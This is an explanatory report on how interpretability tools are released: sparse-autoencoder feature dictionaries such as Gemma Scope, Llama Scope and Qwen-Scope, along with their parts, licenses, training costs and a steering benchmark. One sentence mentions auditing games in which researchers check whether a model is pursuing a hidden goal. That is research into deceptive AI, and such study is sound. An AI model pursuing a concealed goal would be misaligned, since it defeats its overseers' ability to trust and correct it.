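# Open and proprietary release of interpretability tools and feature dictionaries

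## What can be opened or withheld when an interpretability tool is released?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers train a language model rather than writing its behavior by hand, and the result is a file of billions of numbers that people can't understand just by reading it. Researchers therefore train sets of "features" that break the model's internal state into recognizable parts, write software that reads and alters that state while the model runs, and build websites where people can look at the results.

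An interpretability tool has about eight separable parts, and its developer can release any of them without the rest. Google DeepMind offers Gemma Scope, a large collection of features for its Gemma models, for free. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets anyone browse features from many groups. Goodfire, a commercial interpretability company, has published features for two of Meta's Llama models but provided the feature descriptions through its own servers. Other laboratories have trained features on models that outsiders cannot download.

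### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Every layer reads from and adds to a main list for each token, called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with roughly 2.6 billion parameters, this list has 2,304 entries.

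Studying a model one neuron at a time, by checking which texts raise that neuron's value, works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing that neuron activate tells an observer almost nothing about what the model is doing.

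The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of activity across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, in directions no longer at right angles to one another. These features interfere, because switching on one looks a little like switching on its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active together. How much of this carries over to large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about it, and *A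 Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still introduces superposition as a hypothesized cause.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model with readable neurons from the start and concluded that this would not work. They explain why with a toy case. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two inputs, which is harder to interpret. So the readable parts have to come from a second network, trained afterwards on the activations of the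 first. Whoever pays to train this second network can share or withhold it separately from the model.

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to correspond to one recognizable concept. No stricter definition is universally accepted; Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned toward one without committing to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for a direction produced by training and "feature" for the concept the host model is assumed to represent. Most earlier papers, and Neuronpedia's pages, use "feature" for both.

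### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The most common way to find features is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation vector **x**, rewrites it as a short list of active features, and rebuilds the vector from that list. The vector has *n* entries and the SAE has *M* features, where *M* is much larger than *n*.

The encoder multiplies **x** by a matrix and adds a bias, a fixed offset for each feature. This gives every feature a raw score:

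$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

An activation function then settles which scores survive. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU, which gives each feature *i* its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.4 becomes 0 and a score of 3.1 stays 3.1. The decoder takes the surviving values and rebuilds the activation vector:

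$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the few directions that are switched on, plus a constant. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

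The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of nonzero entries of **f**, which is the number of features active at once. The dictionary's L0 is the average of that number over many tokens.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, stresses that the two terms trade off against each other. A higher λ gives a shorter list that is easier to read but a worse copy of the activations. Earlier SAEs penalized the total size of the feature values instead of their number, which pushes all the values down. That older penalty also allows duplicates, since two features at half strength add the same penalty as one at full strength. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a post from September 2024, reports such "echo" features in a dictionary trained that way. Penalizing the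 number of features is harder to train because the count changes in jumps, so a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves it the same and provides no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a smoothed estimate of the gradient close to each threshold.

Makers usually offer dictionaries at several settings of this trade-off. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor collection for the Gemma 3 models, has dictionaries with target L0 values of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and Google recommends the middle band for most work. Goodfire's two Llama dictionaries have L0 values of 91 and 121. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, an L0 of 50 means about 50 features, or 0.3 percent, are active on a typical token, few enough for a person to read through.

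Researchers judge an SAE's reconstruction of a vector by substituting it for the original in the running model and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues use this as their main test, though they add that the field had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

A dictionary's weights file can be small, but its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where *n* = 2,304, a dictionary of *M* = 16,384 features has encoder and decoder matrices of 16,384 × 2,304 = 37,748,736 numbers each. The encoder biases and thresholds add 16,384 each and the decoder bias adds 2,304, for a total of 75,532,544 parameters, or about 302 megabytes at four bytes each. Gemma Scope also has dictionaries of about a million features, and one of those for the same spot in the same model has some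 4.8 billion parameters, more than the model itself. The weights file of Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 gigabytes, which is what 65,536 features would take at four bytes per parameter on that model's 8,192-wide activations.

### The parts of a release

A complete release would include the host model's weights, the dictionary's weights, labels and example texts for the features, the activations used in training, the training code, an inference engine, a hosted interface, and a written report of the findings.

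All other uses of a feature dictionary depend on the host model's weights. Without them, a researcher cannot run a new text through the model to see which features respond, measure how faithful the dictionary is, or steer the model. Steering requires access to the middle of a running model. The researcher stops the model at the relevant layer, computes the feature values, raises or lowers one of them, decodes the altered values, and adds back the part of the original activations that the dictionary failed to capture. The model then continues from there.

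If the dictionary's weights are not released, an outsider who has the host model can still train a dictionary at their own expense, but its features will be different. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the "feature 4,812" that a published result describes. A maker can also withhold part of the weights. Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features from its Llama dictionaries before release, and invites safety researchers to request them. Someone who studies harmful behavior in those models would want these features.

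Labels and example texts make a feature dictionary easier to understand, because training produces a numbered list of directions without names. Goodfire's 2024 procedure collected texts that activated a feature strongly or weakly and asked the language model Claude what they had in common. It then tested whether the resulting label could distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. Goodfire reported that the procedure struggled with many of the most influential features, because they fire on punctuation and formatting tokens and Claude tended to describe the token instead of the context.

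Researchers without labels can make their own, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a project of the research group EleutherAI, supplies an open source pipeline for writing and scoring them. The quality of automatic labels varies. In Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia hosts, a small Gemini model labeled feature 45033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" (a fashion house, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees). Nobody had scored that label, and the site had no explanation for feature 44875.

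Training activations are by far the largest part. Lieberum and colleagues report that activations for 8 billion tokens, from a single place in Gemma 2 9B, fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, which few outsiders could download even if Google offered them. Withholding them does little harm if the host model and the training text are available, since anyone can then regenerate them. Without the activations or the means to regenerate them, a researcher cannot retrain at another width or sparsity on the same data, or find out whether a concept is missing from the dictionary because the model lacks it or because it never appeared in the text. The choice of text matters a good deal. Goodfire tried ordinary web text and chat transcripts for its Llama dictionary and found that features from web text carried over poorly to chat.

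When developers withhold training code but describe their recipe, other teams lose time more than knowledge. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues give the learning rate, batch size and warm-up schedule, among other details, and their group open-sourced Mishax, a library that adapts the group's code to new Gemma models. A team that wants to apply the method to a new model still has to rebuild the training infrastructure, which for Gemma Scope included shared servers to feed activations from disk fast enough for training.

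An inference engine is the software that runs the model. Ordinary engines are built for speed and expose little of the model's internals, while general research libraries expose more but run slowly. In August 2026, Neuronpedia's founder Johnny Lin released an engine for interpretability work. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard points, the same across model families, where users can read or write activations. It reports more than 40 times the throughput of the widely used Transformers library on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers can study small models without such an engine, but experiments that need millions of tokens become impractical on large ones. Errors can also go unnoticed, since Lin's team found that several existing engines returned incorrect activations when it checked the new engine against them.

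A hosted interface lets people use a tool without running it themselves. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site needs no setup and no GPU, the specialized processor that large models run on. Without the interface, a student with only a laptop could do very little with the tool, even if all the weights were freely available. A host can also offer only some functions. In January 2026, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page let visitors browse Goodfire's features, but they had to ask the team to enable testing on new text.

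Written findings are easy to overlook because they aren't a file that people load. Goodfire's 2024 post reports that features seemed to become readable before they became useful for steering, and that suppressing a behavior often took several features, while encouraging it took one. If a developer releases a tool but withholds such findings, outsiders with only the weights have to repeat the experiments to learn them.

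### Open weights, open source, free and paid access

People often call any generous release "open source". Four arrangements hide under the phrase, and they leave the user holding quite different things.

When weights are open, users can download the trained parameters, run them on any suitable machine, and keep using them if the developer stops supporting them. But users do not get what they would need to produce the weights themselves. For example, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, Meta has not disclosed the training data, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open source licenses, does not recognize the model's license.

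Open source code is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under its license. Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), anyone can now run a private copy of the platform with their own models and dictionaries, or take one component and replace the others. Lin also released more than four terabytes of data, including over 50 million feature explanations. Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia, licenses the code and data under the permissive MIT license.

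Free hosted access lets users send text to someone else's computers and get results back without paying. Neuronpedia offers this through its public site, but it also releases its code and data exports, and the two kinds of access are easy to confuse. If the site closed, a university could use the code and data to set up a copy, though it would have to find processors to run live tests. This would not be possible with a free service whose code is private.

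Paid access works the same way technically but adds a price and a contract. It may come with better support, but anyone checking someone else's result then needs a budget and the provider's consent.

A provider can end hosted access, whatever it charges. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice added to its 2024 post that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Goodfire did not name Ember, its hosted interpretability service, but in August 2026 the published pages for its Llama dictionaries still sent readers to Ember for the feature labels. Those releases combine open weights for the feature directions with hosted access to their labels. The weights will remain usable if Goodfire ends the service, but experiments that relied on the service may not be repeatable.

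### Why the host model matters, and how its license travels

A feature dictionary works on activations from one place in one model. A dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, takes in the 2,304 numbers that layer produces when the model runs. Activations from another model usually have a different length, and even where the length matches, the directions mean something else. As a partial exception, Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work fairly well on the version Google tuned from it for conversation. Without the model, someone can still compare the dictionary's directions with each other and read saved examples, but cannot test anything new. This is why a published dictionary for a closed model would be much less useful than one for an open model, and why Lieberum and colleagues complain that earlier sparse autoencoder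 work on proprietary models was hard for others to build on.

Using a dictionary can also require accepting the license of the model it was trained on. Google published the Gemma Scope dictionaries under CC-BY-4.0, which requires little beyond credit, but Gemma 2 comes under Google's own terms, and a user of the dictionaries needs both. The *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who passes on Gemma, or a "Model Derivative" of it, to pass on Google's use restrictions too. If a user breaks the terms, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. The terms do not mention dictionaries. They define a derivative to include "works based on Gemma", which could arguably include a dictionary, and models trained to perform similarly to Gemma, which does not seem to, because a dictionary does not imitate Gemma. Google's choice of a separate license suggests that Google itself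 sees its dictionaries as a distinct work.

Goodfire, an independent company, trained its feature dictionary for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on its own computers, but anyone who uses the dictionary agrees to Meta's license by doing so. The *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or train an AI model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Goodfire's file is called Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50.

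A host model with a more permissive license avoids this problem. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, and Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), describes it as the first Gemma generation with an OSI-approved license. A dictionary for Gemma 4 inherits almost no license obligations from the model beyond notices and attribution. The older terms still govern Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the host models for both Gemma Scope collections.

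### Three claims about commercialization

Companies have begun to build and sell these tools, and people make three claims about the effects. The first is that commercialization fragments shared infrastructure because each firm builds its own dictionaries, formats and engines, so researchers can no longer reuse or compare one another's work. People worried about scattered tools before the current products existed. In 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* described SAEs and their data as sitting in different places in "wildly different formats". Evidence that companies make this worse would be duplicated or incompatible tools that result from commercial decisions. The second claim is lock-in, meaning that what companies learn about models, including labels, methods and results as well as dictionaries, reaches only paying customers. Evidence for it would be findings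 that matter to researchers but that outsiders can neither read nor reproduce. The third claim is that commercialization helps, because it pays for tools that the research community reuses and that grants and volunteers would have produced later or not at all. Evidence for it would be released tools that have a commercial funder and that researchers outside the company use.

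## What do the open feature dictionaries contain, and what did they cost?

Google DeepMind published the first large open collection of feature dictionaries, Gemma Scope, in July 2024, and a much bigger successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. Fudan University, Alibaba and several individuals have also released dictionaries. These sets differ greatly in how much of a model they cover, and covering more of it is the main thing that makes them expensive.

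### Gemma Scope

Before Gemma Scope, researchers who trained dictionaries on modern models usually covered a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to cover every layer, because tracing how a model works out an answer requires features at every step of the computation. Each layer of Gemma 2 has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the output of each part and on the residual stream after both parts have added their results to it.

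They did this for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at two widths each. That makes (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 dictionaries, consistent with Google's figure of more than 400. The dictionaries for the 2B model have 16,384 or 65,536 features and those for the 9B model have 16,384 or 131,072, about 25 million in all. Six more dictionaries with about a million features each bring the total past the 30 million that Google announced. Lieberum and colleagues expect many of these features to overlap, so there are probably fewer than 30 million distinct concepts. They also trained each dictionary at several sparsity settings, which brings the release to over 2,000 sets of weights.

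The largest Gemma 2 model, 27B, has dictionaries at only three of its 46 layers, and the conversation-tuned 9B model also has them at three. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 features, at one middle layer each of the 2B and 9B models. These let researchers study feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a narrow dictionary splits into several specialized ones in a wider dictionary.

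Training the Gemma Scope dictionaries took more than 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. According to Google's announcement, this was about 15 percent of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate some of that model's training labels. Google trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text.

Storage was the other large cost. Google saved about 20 pebibytes to disk. Gemma 2 9B accounts for roughly 12 of these, at about 100 tebibytes for each of its 126 places, and Gemma 2 2B accounts for about 5. The rest came from the longer training runs, the 27B model and some spare tokens.

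Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk rather than generating them during training and discarding them. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the model over the text again. Storage is worthwhile when many dictionaries train on the same activations, as theirs did while they tried different sparsity settings. Generating activations during training can be better for a team that knows its settings in advance, so a small group that trains one dictionary per layer can avoid most of the storage cost.

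### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and conversation-tuned versions. Every layer of these ten models has SAEs at the same three places as before, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features. The layers at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of each model's depth have a wider choice of settings, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million features.

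Every layer also has transcoders, which the first collection offered only for Gemma 2 2B. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes in what an MLP is about to read, **x**, and predicts what the MLP will output, **y**, from a short list of active features. Google trained versions with and without a direct path from input to output, called a skip connection. With it, the prediction is:

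$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between **y** and **ŷ** while keeping few features active. The last term captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to describe the rest. In Google's tests, transcoders with the skip connection had smaller errors than those without it at the same number of active features.

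Transcoders help researchers trace a model's computation. MLPs are nonlinear, so it is hard to tell how much a feature in one layer contributed to a feature in a later one. If researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns at their values from a particular prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear and easy to calculate. Researchers use these effects to build an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on that prompt.

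Some concepts are spread over several layers, and single-layer dictionaries capture them only in pieces, so Google trained two kinds of multi-layer dictionary. A crosscoder has one set of features for the residual stream at four layers. Each feature reads from one of the four and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the input to one MLP and helps reconstruct the output of that MLP and all later ones.

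Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing resources to train because each layer needs decoder weights for itself and every later layer. A 10-layer model needs 55 sets of decoder weights and a 30-layer model needs 465, while single-layer transcoders need only one set per layer. Google's engineers spread the weights over many devices and started training from finished single-layer dictionaries, leaving out features that repeated one from an earlier layer. Even so, Google released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, presumably because of the resources required. On the 1B model, the cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on an output.

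### Matryoshka training and the flaw it addresses

Google trained the new dictionaries with a method called Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates absorption with a feature that is active on every word starting with E except "Elephant".

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "starts with E" and another for "elephant". If both are active on the word "Elephant", the penalty is λ for each, or 2λ in total. If the elephant feature's direction shifts to include the "starts with E" direction, the general feature can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is only λ, so training favors leaving the general feature off. Someone who uses that feature as a detector will then miss some cases without knowing which.

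Matryoshka training makes the first few features in the dictionary work without the others. It picks a series of nested sizes, $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$, and adds up the reconstruction error at each size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only. In *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release by David Chanin, the sizes are 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. A rare concept like "elephant" is unlikely to be among the first 128 features. If "starts with E" is among them, it has to be active on "Elephant" too, or the smallest reconstruction gets worse. One drawback of the method, which Chanin calls feature hedging, is that a very small dictionary tends to blend concepts that often occur together.

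Google also added a penalty on features that fire too often. The first collection had a cluster of features active on an unusually large share of tokens, and Google found in tests on Gemma 3 that frequent features were slightly harder to label. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

For the conversation-tuned models, Google continued training the base-model dictionaries on chat data. It took the user prompts from two public collections and had the Gemma models write the responses.

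Google stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2 and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to its announcement. The first collection took 20 pebibytes, or about 22.5 petabytes, so storage grew roughly fivefold. The ten Gemma 3 models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so Google trained at least eleven times as many for the dictionaries. To Google's knowledge, no AI laboratory had made a larger open release of interpretability tools.

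### License and loading

Gemma Scope 2 has the same CC-BY-4.0 license as the first collection. Both collections' files are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

Google's page for the 4B model explains how to load a dictionary. The user installs SAELens, a free Python library that Decode maintains, and calls one function with two names. The first is the release, such as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, which contains the residual-stream dictionaries for the conversation-tuned 4B model. The second gives the dictionary's layer, width and sparsity, as in `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`. The user then runs Gemma on some text and passes the activations at the matching layer to the dictionary's encoder. Google suggests dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features for most work. People can also browse the same features on Neuronpedia without writing code.

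### Dictionaries from Fudan, Alibaba and EleutherAI

Less than three months after Gemma Scope, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released a comparable set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at the same three places as Google, plus a transcoder, in each of the model's 32 layers. They trained each in two widths, for a total of 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features. They used SlimPajama, a public text collection, and published their training code, so another team could repeat the whole procedure. One of their stated aims was to save other groups from training the same dictionaries again.

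Their dictionaries are TopK SAEs, which keep the K highest feature scores for each token and set the others to zero, so at most K features are active. After training, the Fudan team replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that K features are active on average. The finished dictionaries therefore work much like Google's JumpReLU ones.

The Fudan team also compared its set with dictionaries that laboratories trained for their own closed models. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features and OpenAI's largest for GPT-4 had 16 million, but each company covered only one layer. The open suites covered many more layers with much smaller dictionaries.

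In May 2026, Alibaba released dictionaries for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It provides two dictionaries per layer, 544 in total, all for the residual stream. Its stated purpose, unlike Google's, is to let developers use features as tools for building and correcting models. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered only in English.

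The Qwen Team trained its dictionaries on Alibaba's in-house text, which outsiders do not have. It also filtered out extremely large activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the team did not specify the cutoff, so anyone checking how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations has to guess it.

A month later, a different group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, described its own dictionaries for Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group used the conversation-tuned models and public text, and had 14 Nvidia H20 processors. For the 1.7B and 4B models, the dictionaries covered attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. For the 8B model, the group had finished only the first nine layers. At publication, it had not released the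 code or weights, but promised to do so "in the coming months".

EleutherAI, the research group with the open labeling pipeline, has a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, which also hosts Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B. EleutherAI also maintains a training library called sparsify. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparsify to train new dictionaries for two small Qwen3 models, with nearly all the default settings and a text sample that EleutherAI had prepared for this kind of training.

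### What one person can train

As of August 2026, Neuronpedia listed no Google dictionaries for Gemma 4, which came out in April. The Gemma 4 dictionaries it listed came from Chanin, and its *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates that release to June. Chanin also trained dictionaries for Qwen 3.5 and for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Other individuals on the list are Bartosz Cywinski, who covered the larger Olmo 3 32B, and Andy Arditi, who covered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

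These releases are much narrower than Google's. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* has one dictionary for Gemma 4 31B, at layer 30. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* has three for Olmo 3 7B, at layers 4, 16 and 28.

Some individuals have trained dictionaries for a whole model. Viv Shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, trained one for each of the 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest Gemma 4 models, and published the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Chanin's earlier Matryoshka release, for two Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 1B, used computing time left over from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

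| Dictionaries | Trained by | Where in the model | Features each | Training tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | three places at all 26 layers | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion |
| Matryoshka SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B | David Chanin, on MATS compute | residual stream, layers 0 to 24 | 33,000 | 750 million |
| gemma-loupe, for Gemma 4 E2B | Viv Shaw | residual stream, all 35 layers | 49,000 | 1 billion |
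| Gemma 4 SAEs, for Gemma 4 E4B | David Chanin | layers 7, 21 and 35 | 66,000 | 1 billion |
| Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE | one developer | residual stream, layer 18 | 41,000 | 200 million |

A single dictionary can be made with little hardware. The developer of *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, in the last row, used one workstation graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. SAELens did not yet support Qwen3.5's unusual architecture, so the developer wrote separate code. The release also includes a catalog of 25 features that are active around words like "however" and "let me". Alibaba's own collection came out a month later and did not include the 4B model.

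Software for training SAEs on ordinary models is ready-made. Decode Research's *Training SAEs* guide shows how to set up a complete SAELens training run in one short configuration, where the user fills in settings such as the learning rate and the number of training tokens.

Memory limits how wide a dictionary one person can train. The 4.8 billion parameters of a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B take up 19 gigabytes. Standard training also keeps a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to about 77 gigabytes before loading the model. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire post, describes fitting the training of a 1,048,576-feature dictionary onto a single GPU by storing numbers at lower precision, provided that the running averages stayed at higher precision. The tests covered one layer each of two small models, so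 the method may not work as well for larger ones.

Individuals can also repair dictionaries that other people have trained. Lieberum and colleagues had found that base-model dictionaries worked fairly well on the conversation-tuned Gemma 2, but this failed badly with Gemma 4. Andrew Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, tested Chanin's base-model dictionaries on the conversation-tuned E4B model by measuring variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that always outputs the average activation. At layer 21 the score was −268, so the squared error was 269 times what the average alone would have given.

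Tawfeek continued the training with about 25 million tokens per layer, compared with the original billion, and raised the scores at all three layers to between 0.81 and 0.87. One run at layer 21 collapsed partway through, after Tawfeek restarted thousands of inactive features too strongly, and needed an extra round of training. Tawfeek also notes that Chanin's Gemma 4 files have no explicit license, so it is unclear what other people may do with them.

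Feature labels are scarcer than dictionary weights. Adam Kruger's small company, Light of Baldr, trained dictionaries for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B and published 104 gigabytes of weights under the Apache 2.0 license. For *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger had two language models label the 50 most informative features at each layer, which covered 3,000 of about 2.6 million features, or 0.1 percent. Kruger's team tested the labels on new text and could confirm only 35.8 percent of them.

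One person with a good GPU can now train a single residual-stream dictionary, or even a full set for a small model, but individuals have not matched the breadth of Google's collections. Individuals' releases in the table offer one width and one sparsity setting at each layer, and Shaw's 35 dictionaries have about 5 billion parameters in total, compared with more than a trillion for Gemma Scope 2. A researcher who wants to compare widths, or to trace computations through a 27B model with transcoders at every layer, still depends on a large laboratory to train the dictionaries or transcoders.

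### Google's reasons, and what it did not release

Lieberum and colleagues explain the first release mainly by cost. They write that steering with a simple direction or training a small classifier on activations is cheap, but that a full set of SAEs is expensive enough to limit what researchers outside industry can attempt. In its announcement, Google added that it hoped to make its Gemma 2 models "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". In a post for developers, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Google presented the collection as a way to learn how to build more understandable and reliable AI systems.

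By the second release, Google's researchers had changed their minds about what the dictionaries were for. Both papers list open problems that outsiders might work on, and the 2024 list included improving SAEs themselves. In 2025 the researchers dropped this category and wrote that they were less excited about new SAE designs than about debugging strange model behavior and analyzing large circuits. They added auditing games, in which researchers try to find out whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, and asked for tasks on which outsiders could compare SAEs with simpler methods.

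Google did not release the text it used to train the dictionaries, so outsiders can't regenerate the original activations. For the base models, that text came from the same distribution as Gemma's training data, which is private.

Both of Google's collections cover only Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Google has not released dictionaries for Gemini, the closed models behind its commercial products, so a researcher who finds an interesting feature in Gemma 3 27B cannot check whether Gemini has a similar one.

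## How useful are released dictionaries, and for how long?

If a laboratory keeps a dictionary private, the loss to other researchers depends on how good it is and how long it would have stayed useful. Google published Gemma Scope, so outside researchers could measure both. Since 2025 they have compared its features with much simpler methods, which have usually performed better when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

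### Steering with Gemma Scope features

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on the conversation-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. They sampled 500 of Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope labels for each of two layers per model. The steered model had to work each labeled concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best strength, and scored the answers to five other instructions.

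A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any one grade makes the whole score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

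Wu and colleagues compared the features with several alternatives. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the wanted behavior. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and steers along the resulting direction. The methods that learn from examples had 144 texts per concept.

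They also tested most of these methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
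| Gemma Scope feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Gemma Scope feature, chosen with example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Choosing features using example texts instead of labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector, but the label led to a different feature being chosen. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels' tendency to describe single words and miss broader ideas explains at least part of the poor result. Still, features that were better at detection were no better at steering, and a method that only counts words was about as good at detecting concepts.

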